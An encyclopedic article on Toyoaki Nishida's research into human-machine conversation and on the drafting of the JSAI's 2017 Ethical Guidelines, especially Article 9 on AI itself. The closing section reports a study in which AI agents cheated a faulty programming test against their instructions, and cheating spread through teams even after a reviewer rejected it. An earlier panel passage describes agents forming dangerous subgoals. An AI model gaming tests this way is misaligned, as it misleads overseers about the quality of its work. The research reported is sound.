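# Toyoaki Nishida and the Ethical Guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

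## Nishida's career and his research on conversation between people and machines

Toyoaki Nishida (born 1954) is a Japanese computer scientist who studies how people converse and how machines can take part. He taught for many years at Kyoto University, and from 2010 to 2012 he was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the learned society of AI researchers in Japan. He was later a member of the JSAI's Ethics Committee, which wrote the nine Ethical Guidelines that the organization published in February 2017. The ninth applies to AI itself, which must be able to follow the guidelines if it is to become a member or "quasi-member" of society.

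### Career

Nishida took all his degrees at Kyoto University, ending with a doctorate in engineering in 1984. His first books were on natural language processing and on qualitative reasoning, a way for programs to reason about physical systems without exact numbers. According to *Program Officer (PO) NISHIDA Toyoaki*, a profile by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), he became an associate professor at Kyoto in 1988 and then held chairs at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (from 1993), the University of Tokyo (from 1999) and Kyoto again (from 2004). In 2020 he became professor emeritus at Kyoto and dean of informatics at the public University of Fukuchiyama, where he has been a director and vice president since 2022. The university's *講師一覧* (2026), a list of lecturers, shows him still in both posts and credits him with proposing the fields of social intelligence design,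 conversational informatics and "common ground" studies.

JSAI's first president took office in July 1986, and the society marked its fortieth anniversary in 2026. JSAI lists Nishida as its thirteenth president, from 10 June 2010 to 14 June 2012. By then he had also edited its journal and sat on its board. The society was a modest-sized body of specialists. In the fiscal year he stepped down, it printed about 3,370 copies of each issue of the journal, and its 17 research groups heard 372 papers at 44 meetings.

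### Why study conversation

Conversational informatics is Nishida's name for the study of conversation by measuring it, modelling it and building machines that take part in it. *Conversational Informatics* (Nishida, 2005), a two-page paper for the JSAI's annual conference, proposed it as a field that would join computer science to cognitive psychology and cultural anthropology. The idea came out of discussions in a government-funded project he led, which aimed to let people communicate by voice, face and gesture without having to notice the computers helping them.

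He made the practical case two years later in a survey article, *Conversational Informatics and Human-Centered Web Intelligence*. Nishida starts with the example of a lecturer who has to connect a laptop to a projector in an unfamiliar room. The switches are in a different place in every room, and a few local people know where, but nobody writes it down because keeping the notes up to date takes too much work. A colleague can help in seconds by looking at the panel, pointing and saying "here is the switch". Without the gesture and the gaze, the word "here" is useless. Nishida calls what is missing information grounding, meaning the user's awareness of how a piece of information connects to the real world.

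His solution was to store the scene along with what was said. He called each stored unit a conversation quantum. One part describes the interaction, such as the speaker looking at the switch panel, pointing to the switch, and saying "here is the switch". The other describes the content, in this case the location of the switch that lowers the screen in Lecture Room 1. An animated character or a robot can use both parts to act out the scene later for someone who was not there.

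### From recordings to models

The Kyoto group fitted out a laboratory, the IMADE room (short for Interaction Measurement, Analysis and Design Environment), to build such records and to learn how people manage these exchanges. Participants wore headset microphones, motion-capture markers and eye trackers while cameras filmed them. A common clock timestamped every data stream, so a researcher could match a glance to the word it accompanied. The group's software, iCorpusStudio, displayed video, sound and movement on one timeline and let the researcher add labels. Yasuyuki Sumi, a colleague of Nishida's on the project, said the long-term aim was a dictionary and a grammar of nonverbal behaviour. *Multimodal Data Analysis of Multiparty Conversation* (Sumi, 2011) describes attempts to infer from the recordings how actively each person took part, and to find patterns in them that recur over time.

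In one early recording, a group worked on a design task in front of two panels and at some point drifted from the left one to the right one. On casual viewing, one participant seemed to lead the move. Nishida reports that the synchronised record of gaze, gesture, posture and speech made it seem more likely that this person had simply dropped out of the conversation and that somebody else had started the move. He presents this single case as an illustration of what the equipment was for.

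Other findings were closer to rules an engineer could use, such as how gaze can help predict who will speak next. In conversations with two listeners, the one who is about to speak tends to look at the current speaker as the turn ends, while the other tends to look at the next speaker before that person has said anything. The 2005 paper also mentions an experiment in which participants had to hide whether they were telling the truth. Their blinking just after the start and end of an utterance differed between true and false statements.

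Ryo Ishii and Yukiko Nakano, who later worked with Nishida on the same problem, published a clear example in 2008 of how a regularity of this sort can be turned into a program that an agent can use. They wanted an agent to be able to tell when its listener had lost interest. For *Estimating the Degree of Conversational Engagement Based on User's Gaze Behaviors*, they first used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person operates the agent while the user believes it is automatic. They recorded where users looked, and asked both the users and observers when interest had flagged. By comparing these records, they identified sequences of gaze shifts that differed from those of an attentive listener. They then wrote an algorithm to detect such sequences during a live conversation, and adjusted it for each user because people differ in how much they look around. When the estimate of engagement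 fell, the agent changed its behaviour. The version with the individual adjustment did better in their evaluation.

Nishida, Nakazawa and colleagues (2014) cover this work in a textbook, *Conversational Informatics*. They call their approach "data-intensive" and describe techniques for capturing conversations in three dimensions and for surrounding a participant with a simulated setting. They also discuss older theory from outside engineering, including the study of turn-taking and joint activity theory, which treats a conversation as something the participants do together.

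### Agents and robots in use

An embodied conversational agent has a real or drawn body that it uses for gaze and gesture. It needs many programs running at once, such as speech recognition, head tracking, dialogue management, a model of mood, and animation of the face and hands. Nishida's group and its partners wrote a common framework for these programs called GECA (Generic Embodied Conversational Agent). The components exchange messages through a shared store, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the rest.

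The robots are the clearest example of a model of conversation governing behaviour. Nishida describes a pair built to pass a skill from one person to another. The first, the listener, watched an instructor explain a task and filmed the important moments. Ten position sensors on the instructor's body, and more on nearby objects, fed data to a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of something unobserved from the available evidence. The robot used it to estimate whether the instructor was talking to the robot or about an object. When the instructor pointed at something, the robot turned to look at it, which both reassured the instructor and aimed the camera. The second robot, the presenter, showed the resulting clips to a novice on a small screen on its arm, and adjusted its gaze and posture to suit what the novice was doing.

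Nishida compared the presenter with a screen in a fixed position. He reports that the presenter reduced task completion to about 63% of the baseline (presumably the time taken), interaction time to about 50% and the frequency of interaction to 54%. He does not give the number of participants, so the figures suggest only that the idea was workable.

The trial with the most detailed figures took place on 20 April 2007, at an open day of Japan's National Food Research Institute. An animated character on a large screen asked visitors multiple-choice questions about food, such as the proper temperature for a refrigerator, told them whether they were right, and explained the answer if they were not. A simple numerical model of emotion controlled the character's expression. Attempting an answer raised its mood values, a correct answer raised them further, a wrong one lowered them, and a long silence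 raised its boredom value. In six hours, 307 visitors played 87 games in small groups. Most of those who filled in the questionnaire said they had enjoyed the game and found the character's information trustworthy.

That is a respectable turnout, but it is little evidence for the theory, because the agent was not compared with, for example, a plain quiz machine, and people at an open day tend to be pleased. Visitors answered on a touch panel because the developers thought more complex sensors were unstable and might worry the public. The agent therefore displayed nonverbal behaviour without perceiving any.

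Hung-Hsuan Huang, who had developed the quiz agent, took up that gap with Nishida. People who play a quiz in a group talk among themselves before answering, and an agent that interrupts at the wrong moment is a nuisance. In *Evaluating a Virtual Agent Who Responses Attentively to Multiple Players*, Huang and Nishida (2013) used the players' face movements and the sound of their discussion to estimate how lively the group was and which player was leading it. The program used these estimates to choose whether and when to speak, whom to address, and what kind of remark to make. They had to add a physical pointer because several people standing in front of a flat screen cannot easily tell which of them the character is looking at. They tested the system with questionnaires, a separate measure of implicit attitudes, and video analysis. Both estimates worked, and players paid more attention and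 joined in more when the pointer made it clearer whom the agent was addressing.

### Social Intelligence Design

Nishida saw his research on conversation as part of a broader study of social intelligence. In May 2001 he founded a series of international workshops on Social Intelligence Design, which covered how groups solve problems and learn together, and how to design technology that helps them do it. In the 2007 survey, Nishida divides social intelligence into three levels. At the base, people establish that they are communicating at all, through exchanges on the scale of milliseconds. At the next level, small groups negotiate or collaborate, and at the top, a whole community combines what its members know. Conversational informatics belongs mostly to the base level, and he thought that researchers still had to find out how the levels affect one another.

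An early attempt at the top level was the Public Opinion Channel, which Nishida and several colleagues developed from about 2000 as a kind of interactive network broadcasting to help a community build shared knowledge. The later scheme for circulating conversation quanta had a similar purpose. A server stored scenes from real conversations, and agents or robots replayed them to other members of the community. For the middle step, the group built the Sustainable Knowledge Globe, a program that let a user lay out a large collection of such material on a sphere, zoom in on any region, and have an animated agent present what was there. Nishida thought that people remember where they put things, so a stable landscape could make up for the limits of memory over many years.

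The scheme's weak point was that researchers in 2007 were still encoding the scenes by hand, with a semi-automatic method only in preparation. The scheme itself was a response to the work involved in keeping local knowledge written down. Using existing text partly addressed the problem. Sadao Kurohashi and colleagues automatically turned collections of short documents into spoken scripts with summary slides, which an agent could then deliver.

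### Language models and the machine as participant

Language-model assistants have since removed much of that difficulty. Yoshinobu Kano, editor of the society's *Transactions*, wrote in a 2026 address published by JSAI that ten years earlier people had spoken of dialogue systems almost indistinguishable from human beings as distant dreams. Nishida's agents mostly delivered material that somebody had recorded or scripted, whereas a language model composes its own replies on nearly any subject. The problem Nishida's group worked on hardest is less settled, because typed chat avoids it. The user ends a turn by pressing a key, and neither side needs to follow the other's gaze. A robot in a room with three people still has to work out who is talking to whom and when it may speak.

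All of this research treats a machine as a possible participant in conversation. In the 2005 paper, Nishida describes conversational agents as a technology that makes the computer a social agent able to converse with people in the ordinary way. In the 2007 survey, he writes that agents and robots "play a role of a participant in a conversation scene". He is describing their function. A listener robot has this role if the instructor talks to it, follows its gaze and waits for its response. The design does not depend on whether the robot understands the lesson, and the quiz agent's emotions were a few numbers that went up and down.

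He expected the role to change the people as well. One line of work in the survey concerns mutual adaptation, in which a person and a robot each adjust to the other. The researchers first watched how two people do this, then how a person does it with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. Only after that did they plan to build a robot that adapts by itself. In NII Today's *I Want to Get to the Heart of Communication* (2014), Nishida interviewed Mayumi Bono, who had helped to develop the IMADE room. Whether a robot could be a member of a conversation was still an open question, and Bono's new project examined whether one could join an *idobata kaigi*, the idle talk of neighbours around a well, where there is no task to complete and no instructor to follow.

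## How the society's ethical guidelines were drafted and what they ask of researchers

JSAI set up its Ethics Committee in 2014, two years after Nishida's term as president ended, when Hitoshi Matsubara held the post. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who chaired the committee, later said the society acted because the public was paying more attention to AI. His account is in *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017), JSAI's detailed record of a public debate at its annual conference.

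In the same record, someone who sent in comments before the debate mentioned a different view, that the committee had grown out of "the cover problem", and wanted the committee to sort out its position on freedom of expression. In January 2014 the cover of the society's journal had shown a female robot holding a broom, which critics attacked as sexist. The dates make the link plausible, but it is unconfirmed. The commenter was repeating what others said, and Matsuo did not mention the cover when he described the founding.

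### Starting with researchers

Matsuo's slides from June 2016 list nine members. Nishida is listed first, without a title or a stated task. Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda, Hiromitsu Hattori and Matsuo himself were also AI researchers, and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo studied the relationship between technology and society. The other three came from outside academia: the science-fiction and fantasy novelist Satoshi Hase, the business consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. The group's mission was to clarify the good and bad effects of AI on society and to get people discussing them.

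The drafters began by asking what the ethics of AI was, and after many meetings they still had no answer. According to Matsuo, they could not even agree on what AI was. They decided to settle the ethics of researchers first and build on that.

Ema's talk at the 2017 debate helps show how much this left out. In JSAI's English report of the talks, she separates research ethics, such as honesty and social responsibility, from "AI ethics", which covers how to develop and govern the technology and how it affects society. A third category, "ethical AI", concerns machines that themselves behave morally. Ema placed the Ethical Guidelines mostly under research ethics, which applies to any science, and thought that people besides engineers needed to help discuss the wider subjects.

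The committee also felt pressure to produce something. Matsuo's slides describe an AI boom in which people outside the field might, without much thought, issue something like "three laws of AI" (after Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots). He did not want the subject to become a tool for politics or marketing, and he thought researchers would have to speak publicly to prevent this. He offered a code for researchers as one concrete proposal that people could accept or reject.

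### The draft code and Tutiya's advice

The committee put its ten-article draft code up for discussion at the annual conference on 6 June 2016, warning that it was not the society's official position. JSAI's notices show that the committee opened its website the same day, posted the draft the next day, and published answers to audience comments by 30 June.

The philosopher Shun Tutiya, one of the speakers, asked in his slides why AI researchers must not yet talk about the ethics of AI. He reasoned that they had not decided what responsibility they bore to society for their own results, and that they were only one element of a society with AI in it and so had no special authority over the whole. He concluded from both reasons that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence needed a code. It would work rather like the Hippocratic oath, as a public declaration that AI researchers were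 not a cult.

He then sorted the draft's articles. In some, such as those on harm, law, privacy and fairness, researchers accepted the same ethics as other citizens. Others covered their duties as specialists, including honest claims, warnings about danger and continued study. He found overlap and confusion among the articles. He also thought the code needed a "meta-article" committing researchers to follow it and to make sure others did. He thought the committee might rearrange the text to account for the peculiarities of AI as a product. Finally, he advised the committee not to declare anything researchers could not do, and to put the details in a separate guide to conduct.

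Tutiya nonetheless supported the project. In the explanation he published with the final text, Matsuo (2017) quotes him as praising the society for letting the public know that researchers "are not mad scientists". Matsuo adds that this accurately described the committee's intentions.

The committee next collected comments online and from ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee, and produced a revised version in December 2016. The board approved the final text in February 2017. At the debate that May, Matsuo recalled that the members had struggled to agree, that people had complained about the wording, and that the board had once voted the text down before approving it. He did not give the board's reasons, but Takeda's account of the later changes suggests that the board was worried about creating obligations.

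### From ten articles to nine

The draft code was meant for everyone engaged in AI research and development, who would pledge to comply with it, but the final Japanese text applies only to members of JSAI. The committee condensed the ten draft articles into seven and added two more, Article 5 on safety and Article 9 on AI itself.

The most visible change is in the attitude researchers are to take towards the public. Under Article 6 of the draft, they were to "enlighten" society about what AI could and could not do, and if society held mistaken beliefs about AI, they were to argue for what they believed to be right. The draft said little about researchers' own mistakes. Under Article 8 of the final text, members must still try to improve public understanding, but they must also recognise that society has many voices, learn from it in earnest and keep up a constant dialogue. The new preamble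 adds that researchers must learn from society "with humility".

The committee also removed several specific duties:

- Researchers who unintentionally harmed someone were to make good the damage, or at least reduce it if they could not.
- They were not to enter other people's systems or data without permission.
- They were not to use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent.
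- If they found someone misusing AI, they were to demand an explanation, and to take preventive measures if the explanation was not legitimate.

The loss of the duty to repair harm matters most. The final text covers preventing harm and warning people of it at length, but has nothing about what a researcher owes someone already harmed. A learned society might understandably hesitate to include such a duty, because a promise of compensation is hard to keep when a researcher's method ends up in somebody else's product. Tutiya had advised against promises of that kind.

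The draft required researchers to obey the law, but added that those who judged a law to be out of step with the technology must take responsibility for their actions and the results. That could be read as permission to break a law and accept the consequences. Deleting this clause made the guidelines stricter, and Article 2 of the final text simply requires respect for the law.

### What Articles 1 to 8 require

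Articles 1 to 3 concern respect for other people. Members contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, protect human rights and dignity, and respect cultural diversity. They try to remove threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI. They must respect laws, intellectual property and contracts. They must not damage other people's information or property, or use AI with the intention of harming anyone, directly or indirectly. Under Article 3, they must also respect privacy and handle personal information lawfully. This article is probably the most relevant to the daily work of a group like Nishida's, which recorded people's faces, voices and gaze.

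Under Article 4, members who develop AI must recognise that it can cause unfairness and inequality, take care not to discriminate, and try to make AI available to everyone on equal terms. The draft listed forbidden grounds of discrimination, including race, religion, sex and disability, but the final version does not. Under Article 5, members accept responsibility for the safety and control of AI, pay attention to any necessary confidentiality, and try to give users suitable information and warnings. Neither article sets tests or thresholds for deciding whether a system is safe or fair enough.

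Articles 6 and 7 cover honesty about results. Members should not make false or unclear claims, and should explain the limits and problems of their systems in a scientifically sound way. They should check the effects of their work, and must warn society if they find a potential danger. They should also try to prevent others from misusing their work, and to protect anyone who discovers or reports misuse from suffering for it. The duty to warn is the most demanding in the document, because a researcher who follows it may have to go against an employer or sponsor, and the society offers no procedure for doing so.

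Article 8 covers both dialogue with society and self-improvement. It requires members to keep developing their abilities and to help others who want to do the same.

Matsuo said in 2017 that the guidelines' contents were extremely obvious, and he meant that this was intentional. The committee wanted to state the minimum that would let a suspicious public start talking to researchers. That is a fair defence of the general wording, but such wording gives little help when two duties conflict.

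### The Japanese and English wording

At the May 2017 debate, Takeda explained that the board's discussions had led to "should" in the draft being replaced with "strive to" in the approved text, so that the articles would not create obligations. This is true of much of the text, but "must" remains in the parts on respecting the law, not harming others and warning of danger, and Article 3 still refers to a duty.

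An English reader would hardly notice the softening, because the official English version, JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, is often as strict as the draft code. The table gives literal translations of the two Japanese texts beside the official English.

| Subject | Draft code, 2016 | Final Japanese text, 2017 | English version, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
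| Following the text | pledge to comply | try to act with it as a guide | "shall undertake and comply" |
| Threats to human safety | must eliminate them | strive to eliminate them | "need to eliminate the threat" |
| Limits of a system | have a duty to explain them | explain them | "are obliged to explain" |
| People who report misuse | must not suffer for it | strive to see that they do not suffer | "there shall be no loss suffered" |

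The first row matters most because it comes from the preamble's last sentence, which governs everything after it. In the Japanese version, members try to use the guidelines as a guide, whereas in the English version they undertake to obey them.

The translator may have worked from an earlier revision. The English Article 4 calls AI a "resource", as the draft did, but the final Japanese does not. The English preamble also keeps the draft's idea that AI will play a large role for humanity, while the final Japanese refers to richer lives. Anyone who reads only the English will think that the society imposed more on its members than it did.

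### Does the text restrain research?

Neither version contains sanctions or a procedure for complaints. Matsuo wrote in February 2017 that there was no immediate plan to check whether papers submitted to the society or particular research projects followed the guidelines. He added that if most members and most of the public wanted a practical process, the committee would review the text with them. Under the Japanese version, the committee handles questions of interpretation and revision as needed, and the board must approve the outcome.

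When an audience member asked in May 2017 whether the guidelines would restrict members' research, Matsuo said no. He said JSAI was a free place and the guidelines were not meant to constrain anyone. But he thought that society needed to discuss what researchers may and may not do, and he hoped that following the guidelines would help their work have a good influence. Takeda agreed that the guidelines were not a regulation, but said they could be called a constraint in a positive sense.

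According to JSAI's record, Nishida qualified his "no" by distinguishing institutional constraints from those in a person's mind. He said the guidelines were based on the idea that researchers should not think only of papers and business in their work. He did not expect this to lead directly to regulation, but a guideline that constrained no one did not seem quite right to him either.

His answer fits the text better than Matsuo's. A duty to warn society of danger is pointless if it never changes what a researcher does, and with no penalties it can only work through conscience or the opinion of colleagues. How far it has done so is unknown, because the society did not set out to measure it and a constraint in a researcher's mind leaves little evidence.

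Shiono asked whether *Ethically Aligned Design*, a much longer document from the engineers' association IEEE, had any binding force. Danit Gal, who represented the IEEE's ethics initiative at the debate, replied that the document itself was not binding, but that its recommendations could become so through the technical standards the IEEE also writes. The JSAI guidelines could not gain force in this way.

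### Military uses and missing experts

Some commenters thought the text left out too much. One said it did not address dual use (technology with both civilian and military applications), but conceded that doing so would be difficult. Another asked whether the committee had ever discussed the military. Shiono, himself a member, said debate about autonomous weapons hardly existed in Japan.

The panel disagreed on what a researcher should do about it. Gal, who had worked on autonomous weapons during her military service in Israel, doubted that bans would stop every country from developing them. She wanted engineers to keep possible misuse in mind, and noted that the guidelines already covered this. She asked whether engineers should build something simply because they can. Hattori and Takeda said they would build what was technically possible. Hattori wanted to look for better ways to use it,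 while Takeda admitted he could not know whether it would make the world better.

Hori said that he would never do military research himself, but that even a program for playing shogi (Japanese chess) could help someone plan a war. He thought that the individual, the research community, the society and the country each had to face the question separately. He thought JSAI could ask researchers to imagine how their work might be misused and try to prevent it, which is close to Article 7. Article 2 prohibits using AI to harm others, even indirectly. Read literally, it seems to go further and exclude work on weapons, but Hori did not claim that it did.

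Takeda suggested that if the society ever wanted a constraint, it could have researchers identify and assess the social risks of a new technology when they create it.

Other commenters wanted legal scholars and ethicists in the discussion, as in the IEEE's project. The criticism was fair about the committee's membership, since none of its nine members in 2016 was there as a lawyer or an ethicist, although Tutiya and other ethics specialists had advised it. Commenters also asked for more dialogue with the society's members and for concrete questions and answers to accompany the text, and one person found the text too difficult. Matsuo called the guidelines only a beginning and hoped to go on to security and the autonomy of AI.

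### After 2017

The guidelines seem to have stayed the same, since JSAI's list of the committee's news from August 2021 to June 2026 contains no notice of a revision. The committee reported on a symposium about machine learning and fairness in January 2020, took up AI and copyright in 2022, and has run an award for work on the ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) of AI. On 25 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, it posted a message from the society on large generative models. A recommendation for the society's fortieth anniversary followed on 13 June 2026.

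Hiroshi Maruyama, a prominent researcher, thought the general principles were sound but not enough. In an essay on what AI researchers should do, he describes the JSAI and IEEE guidelines as universal, then adds three tasks he considers more urgent. He says researchers should describe the technology correctly, think harder about its actual threats, and face the new questions it raises even when they would rather not. The first task is already in Article 6, so his complaint seems to be more about how researchers were applying the guidelines than about their content.

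Government policy has grown to cover more than a learned society could. In 2017, Ema already pointed to the communications ministry's work on separate guidance for developers and users of AI, and to a Cabinet Office report that responded to public anxiety. In March 2019 the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Like the JSAI text, these cover privacy, safety and fairness, but they also cover education and competition, and apply to government and users as well as developers. Companies have since written their own rules. JEITA's *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026), the Japanese electronics industry association's survey of its members' work on AI ethics, describes firms drawing up principles alongside the ministries' guidelines.

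Japan's AI law of 2025 also relies largely on cooperation. It promotes the development and use of AI and sets no penalties for companies that fail to cooperate, but the government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and issue guidance. The guidelines give JSAI no comparable power over its members. Japanese ministries had long preferred voluntary guidelines for AI, so the resemblance is not evidence that the society influenced the law.

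## Article 9: why AI itself should follow the guidelines

Articles 1 to 8 cover the conduct of researchers, while Article 9 applies to the AI they build. The article, a single sentence in the Japanese text, requires AI to be able to observe the guidelines in the same way as JSAI's members in order to become a member of society or something equivalent to one.

Being able to comply is necessary for an AI to become a member, but it does not make the AI a member automatically, and the sentence does not recommend that any AI join. It applies to existing software only if somebody proposes that software for membership. The official English, which JSAI repeats in its English report of the 2017 debate, is blunter: "AI must abide by the policies described above". It mentions membership only at the end and requires AI to comply, rather than to be able to comply, so a hasty reader could easily take it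 as an order to the machines of 2017. The Japanese heading makes the same mistake easy, because it presents the article as a demand that AI comply with ethics.

Neither version defines "quasi-member" or names anyone to decide whether a particular AI qualifies. The standard is stricter for AI than for people because, under the Japanese preamble, human members only have to try to follow the guidelines.

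The closest match to Article 9 in the draft code was the privacy article, which required both researchers and "systems containing AI" to respect other people's privacy. Tutiya, the philosopher who commented on the draft, had included "the machine question" on his slides, a term philosophers use for the question of whether machines can have moral duties or claims. The slides may have been one source of Article 9, but Matsuo's explanation of the guidelines does not mention them.

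### A rule meant to raise questions

In that explanation, Matsuo calls the article unique to the society's guidelines and stresses its "reflexive nature", meaning that the guidelines apply to things made in accordance with them. He compares this with Asimov's laws of robotics. At the debate he added that if researchers ever build a high-level AI, it must follow the guidelines, and so must any AI it builds. Many of the first eight articles are duties of people who develop AI, so an AI that took on those duties would have to look after the safety of whatever it built and warn society of any danger in it. The comparison with Asimov is loose, because his laws, unlike the guidelines, bind every robot from the start and have an order of priority.

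Matsuo cited Japanese culture as part of the reason for writing a rule for machines that did not yet exist. Comics about the robots Astro Boy and Doraemon had made it easy for people to imagine AI as a member of society. At the debate he also mentioned the myriad gods of Japanese tradition and said that Japan had more industrial robots per head than any other country. That last point is weak support, because people can use assembly-line robots as tools without accepting them as members of society.

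His main aim was to start a discussion. He expected many people to wonder what the article meant and whether AI could follow the guidelines at all. He hoped this would lead them to ask what ethics is and what it would mean for society to accept a machine. He also mentioned the European Union's debate over legal personhood for robots, which is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. When one commenter asked whether the guidelines confused present AI with future AI, Matsuo conceded that they mixed the two.

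Article 9 can hardly fail by that standard, since even ridicule is a form of discussion. Other committee members also read it cautiously. Koichi Hori said the committee took no position on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to people, because society as a whole had to agree on that. He read the article as a question about what people should consider if someone made an AI that could become a member of society. The novelist Satoshi Hase (Takashi in the English reports) said the committee had to draw a line somewhere, and for the time being it could not set a standard more ethical than human beings. He thought the article might need rewriting if AI became more ethical than people, or if it could avoid some serious error in human thinking.

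### Nishida's practical argument

According to JSAI's detailed Japanese record of the debate, Nishida said that he too had pushed for Article 9, and that there was a more practical reason for it than prompting discussion. AI was beginning to make automatic decisions in driving, where lives are at stake, and in trading, where people's property is. People would want to understand such systems and prevent them from doing harm, but society's customs and laws had developed around dealings between humans. He therefore thought it would be useful to give AI a social position, or one like a corporation's.

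Few readers of English can have known that this was Nishida's view, because JSAI did not translate the panel discussion and its English summary attributes the remark to "another panelist". The summary also strengthens the remark into a claim that AI needed to be recognised as a legal person.

A company, like an AI, is not human, yet courts hold it to its contracts and make it pay damages without first deciding whether it has a mind. But a company has money, and directors whom a court can question. A trading program has neither unless the law supplies them, for instance by requiring insurance and a named person in charge. If the law did that, giving the program its own legal status would add little, and it might help the owner avoid liability. Nishida did not discuss this at the debate.

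Danit Gal of the IEEE praised the idea of holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, calling it revolutionary, but she questioned Article 9. She asked whether people should model AI on human beings at all, and how they could build an intelligence like their own when they did not understand their own. Her second objection is the weaker one, because an examiner does not need a theory of human intelligence to check whether a machine follows a rule.

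She also saw a possible double standard, and Hori asked her to explain it. People expect a machine to be rational, moral and intelligible, and to bear responsibility as a person does, but nobody has yet built a machine that can bear it. People write the algorithms and create the data, so she did not see how anyone could hold the AI responsible for the resulting decisions. If the guidelines were to treat AI as a member of society, they would have to give it duties and responsibilities, and she suspected the committee had not thought this through. She wanted Japan to decide whether it expected AI to be an equal, a servant or a superior before bringing it into society.

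Nishida's proposal partly answers her, since giving an AI a legal position is one way to assign it duties, but it does not explain how a machine could carry them out. Article 9 is also one-sided, because it covers what an AI would owe society but not what society might owe the AI.

### Testing a trading system

Nishida's example of trading can show what compliance would involve. Suppose a program buys and sells shares for an investment fund without a person approving each order. The table compares how the program might act with Articles 1 to 8.

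| Article | What the program could do | What presupposes a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contribution to humanity | Avoid investments that its operator has ruled out as harmful | Judging what serves peace, welfare and the public interest |
| 2. Law and harm to others | Keep to market rules, contracts and trading limits | Having no intention to harm anyone |
| 3. Privacy | Use only the personal data that the law allows | Very little |
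| 4. Fairness | Treat all clients' orders by the same rule | Trying to make AI available to everyone equally |
| 5. Safety | Stop on command, limit its losses and warn its users | Recognising its own responsibility |
| 6. Honesty | Report its trades accurately and state its known limits | Acting with sincerity towards society |
| 7. Responsibility to society | Check its results and raise an alarm | Protecting a whistleblower from retaliation |
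| 8. Dialogue and self-improvement | Update itself with new data | Learning from society's many voices and helping others to learn |

The program could do well on privacy and on most of the safety article, because engineers can turn those duties into tests. Article 2 is harder than it looks. When a human trader cancels orders, it is market manipulation if they planned to cancel when they placed them, but not if they later changed their mind. A program's orders might look the same in both cases, so an examiner would have to judge the program by its pattern of cancellations instead of its intention.

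Under Article 7, the program could alert a regulator, but only if the fund had given it a way to do so and allowed it to act without the fund's approval. Article 8 can conflict with Article 5, since a program that keeps updating itself may become harder to predict and control. A language model could do more of what the right-hand column requires because it could discuss its trades and answer complaints, but it still could not protect an employee from being sacked.

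The trading program fails on a strict reading. It could pass if an examiner accepted substitutes for the human parts, as the law does with companies, which meet their obligations through staff and procedures. The Japanese wording, "in the same way as" members, favours the strict reading, but Nishida's practical argument depends on the looser one.

### Tool or partner?

When the panel later turned to autonomy, Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications said that AI was currently a tool and that people designed what it could decide. He saw no problem while the goals people gave it were simple, but he asked what an autonomous AI would do if told to keep its master comfortable. If AI began to find its own goals, he said, people would face a kind of machine they had never dealt with. He added that the issue with a tool is whether people use it well or badly, and that misuse of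 an autonomous AI would do more damage.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who headed a non-profit organisation promoting brain-inspired general AI, explained how an AI system could develop new goals. He compared an autonomous system to a subordinate who thinks for himself and is more capable but also riskier, because he does things his boss did not ask for. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and can come to value the means to a reward for their own sake, much as a child comes to value money. It could therefore develop dangerous subgoals even if people had designed its original goal. Yamakawa suggested kill switches at several levels and ways to detect such subgoals and stop them from forming. He thought this led back to Article 9 and the problem of giving AI something like human ethics.

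Nishida thought the panel was being too negative. He said it was simplistic to equate autonomy with evil and dangerous to call today's AI a tool. He accepted that AI was only a tool in the short term, but expected it to become more like a partner in the long term. He said a person using AI as a tool might do something unethical, and he wanted to bet on the possibility that a person with an autonomous AI would move in a better direction.

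He did not explain how this would happen, but an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016), suggests one way. It sets out views on which the whole committee had broadly agreed, including that human misuse was a more realistic danger than AI that modifies itself and escapes control. A machine that can object to instructions would be useful against misuse because, unlike a hammer, it could refuse to hurt someone. Yamakawa's point still stands, because such a machine may also refuse good instructions.

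Gal then asked whether a partner AI would have freedom of expression and the freedom to decide. Nishida said it should have freedom of expression, because it was important for AI to be able to say what it wanted to say, and it might say something better than people would. On decisions, he said he did not know whether people would make the final judgement.

Hase replied that an AI would need to communicate well enough to fulfil its responsibilities. He did not think society could give equal rights to an AI that could not account for its actions. This adds a condition to Nishida's proposal without contradicting it. An article that Nishida had signed eight months earlier raises a more serious difficulty. In it, Matsuo and colleagues warned that people become too attached to machines that converse, and that such machines might get into people's minds and induce them to buy things, do wrong or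 fall in love. A persuasive AI with freedom of expression would be well placed to do this. Nishida wanted to grant that freedom because people might hear better ideas, which is consistent with restricting manipulation, but he did not say what he would restrict.

### Evidence from AI agents in 2026

In 2017 nobody could test any of this. AI companies now train their models on written rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In practice these rules are closer to the English version of Article 9 than to the Japanese, because they apply to models already in use, whether or not anyone regards the models as members of society. The rules are addressed to the model and, unlike the JSAI guidelines, rank conflicting demands. The company that writes the rules also judges whether its model follows them.

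A model that has been given rules may still break them when it works alongside other models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a danger that the JSAI committee had called credible in its 2016 article. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was a trick that every agent's instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

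In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of one another's submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34%) still cheated.

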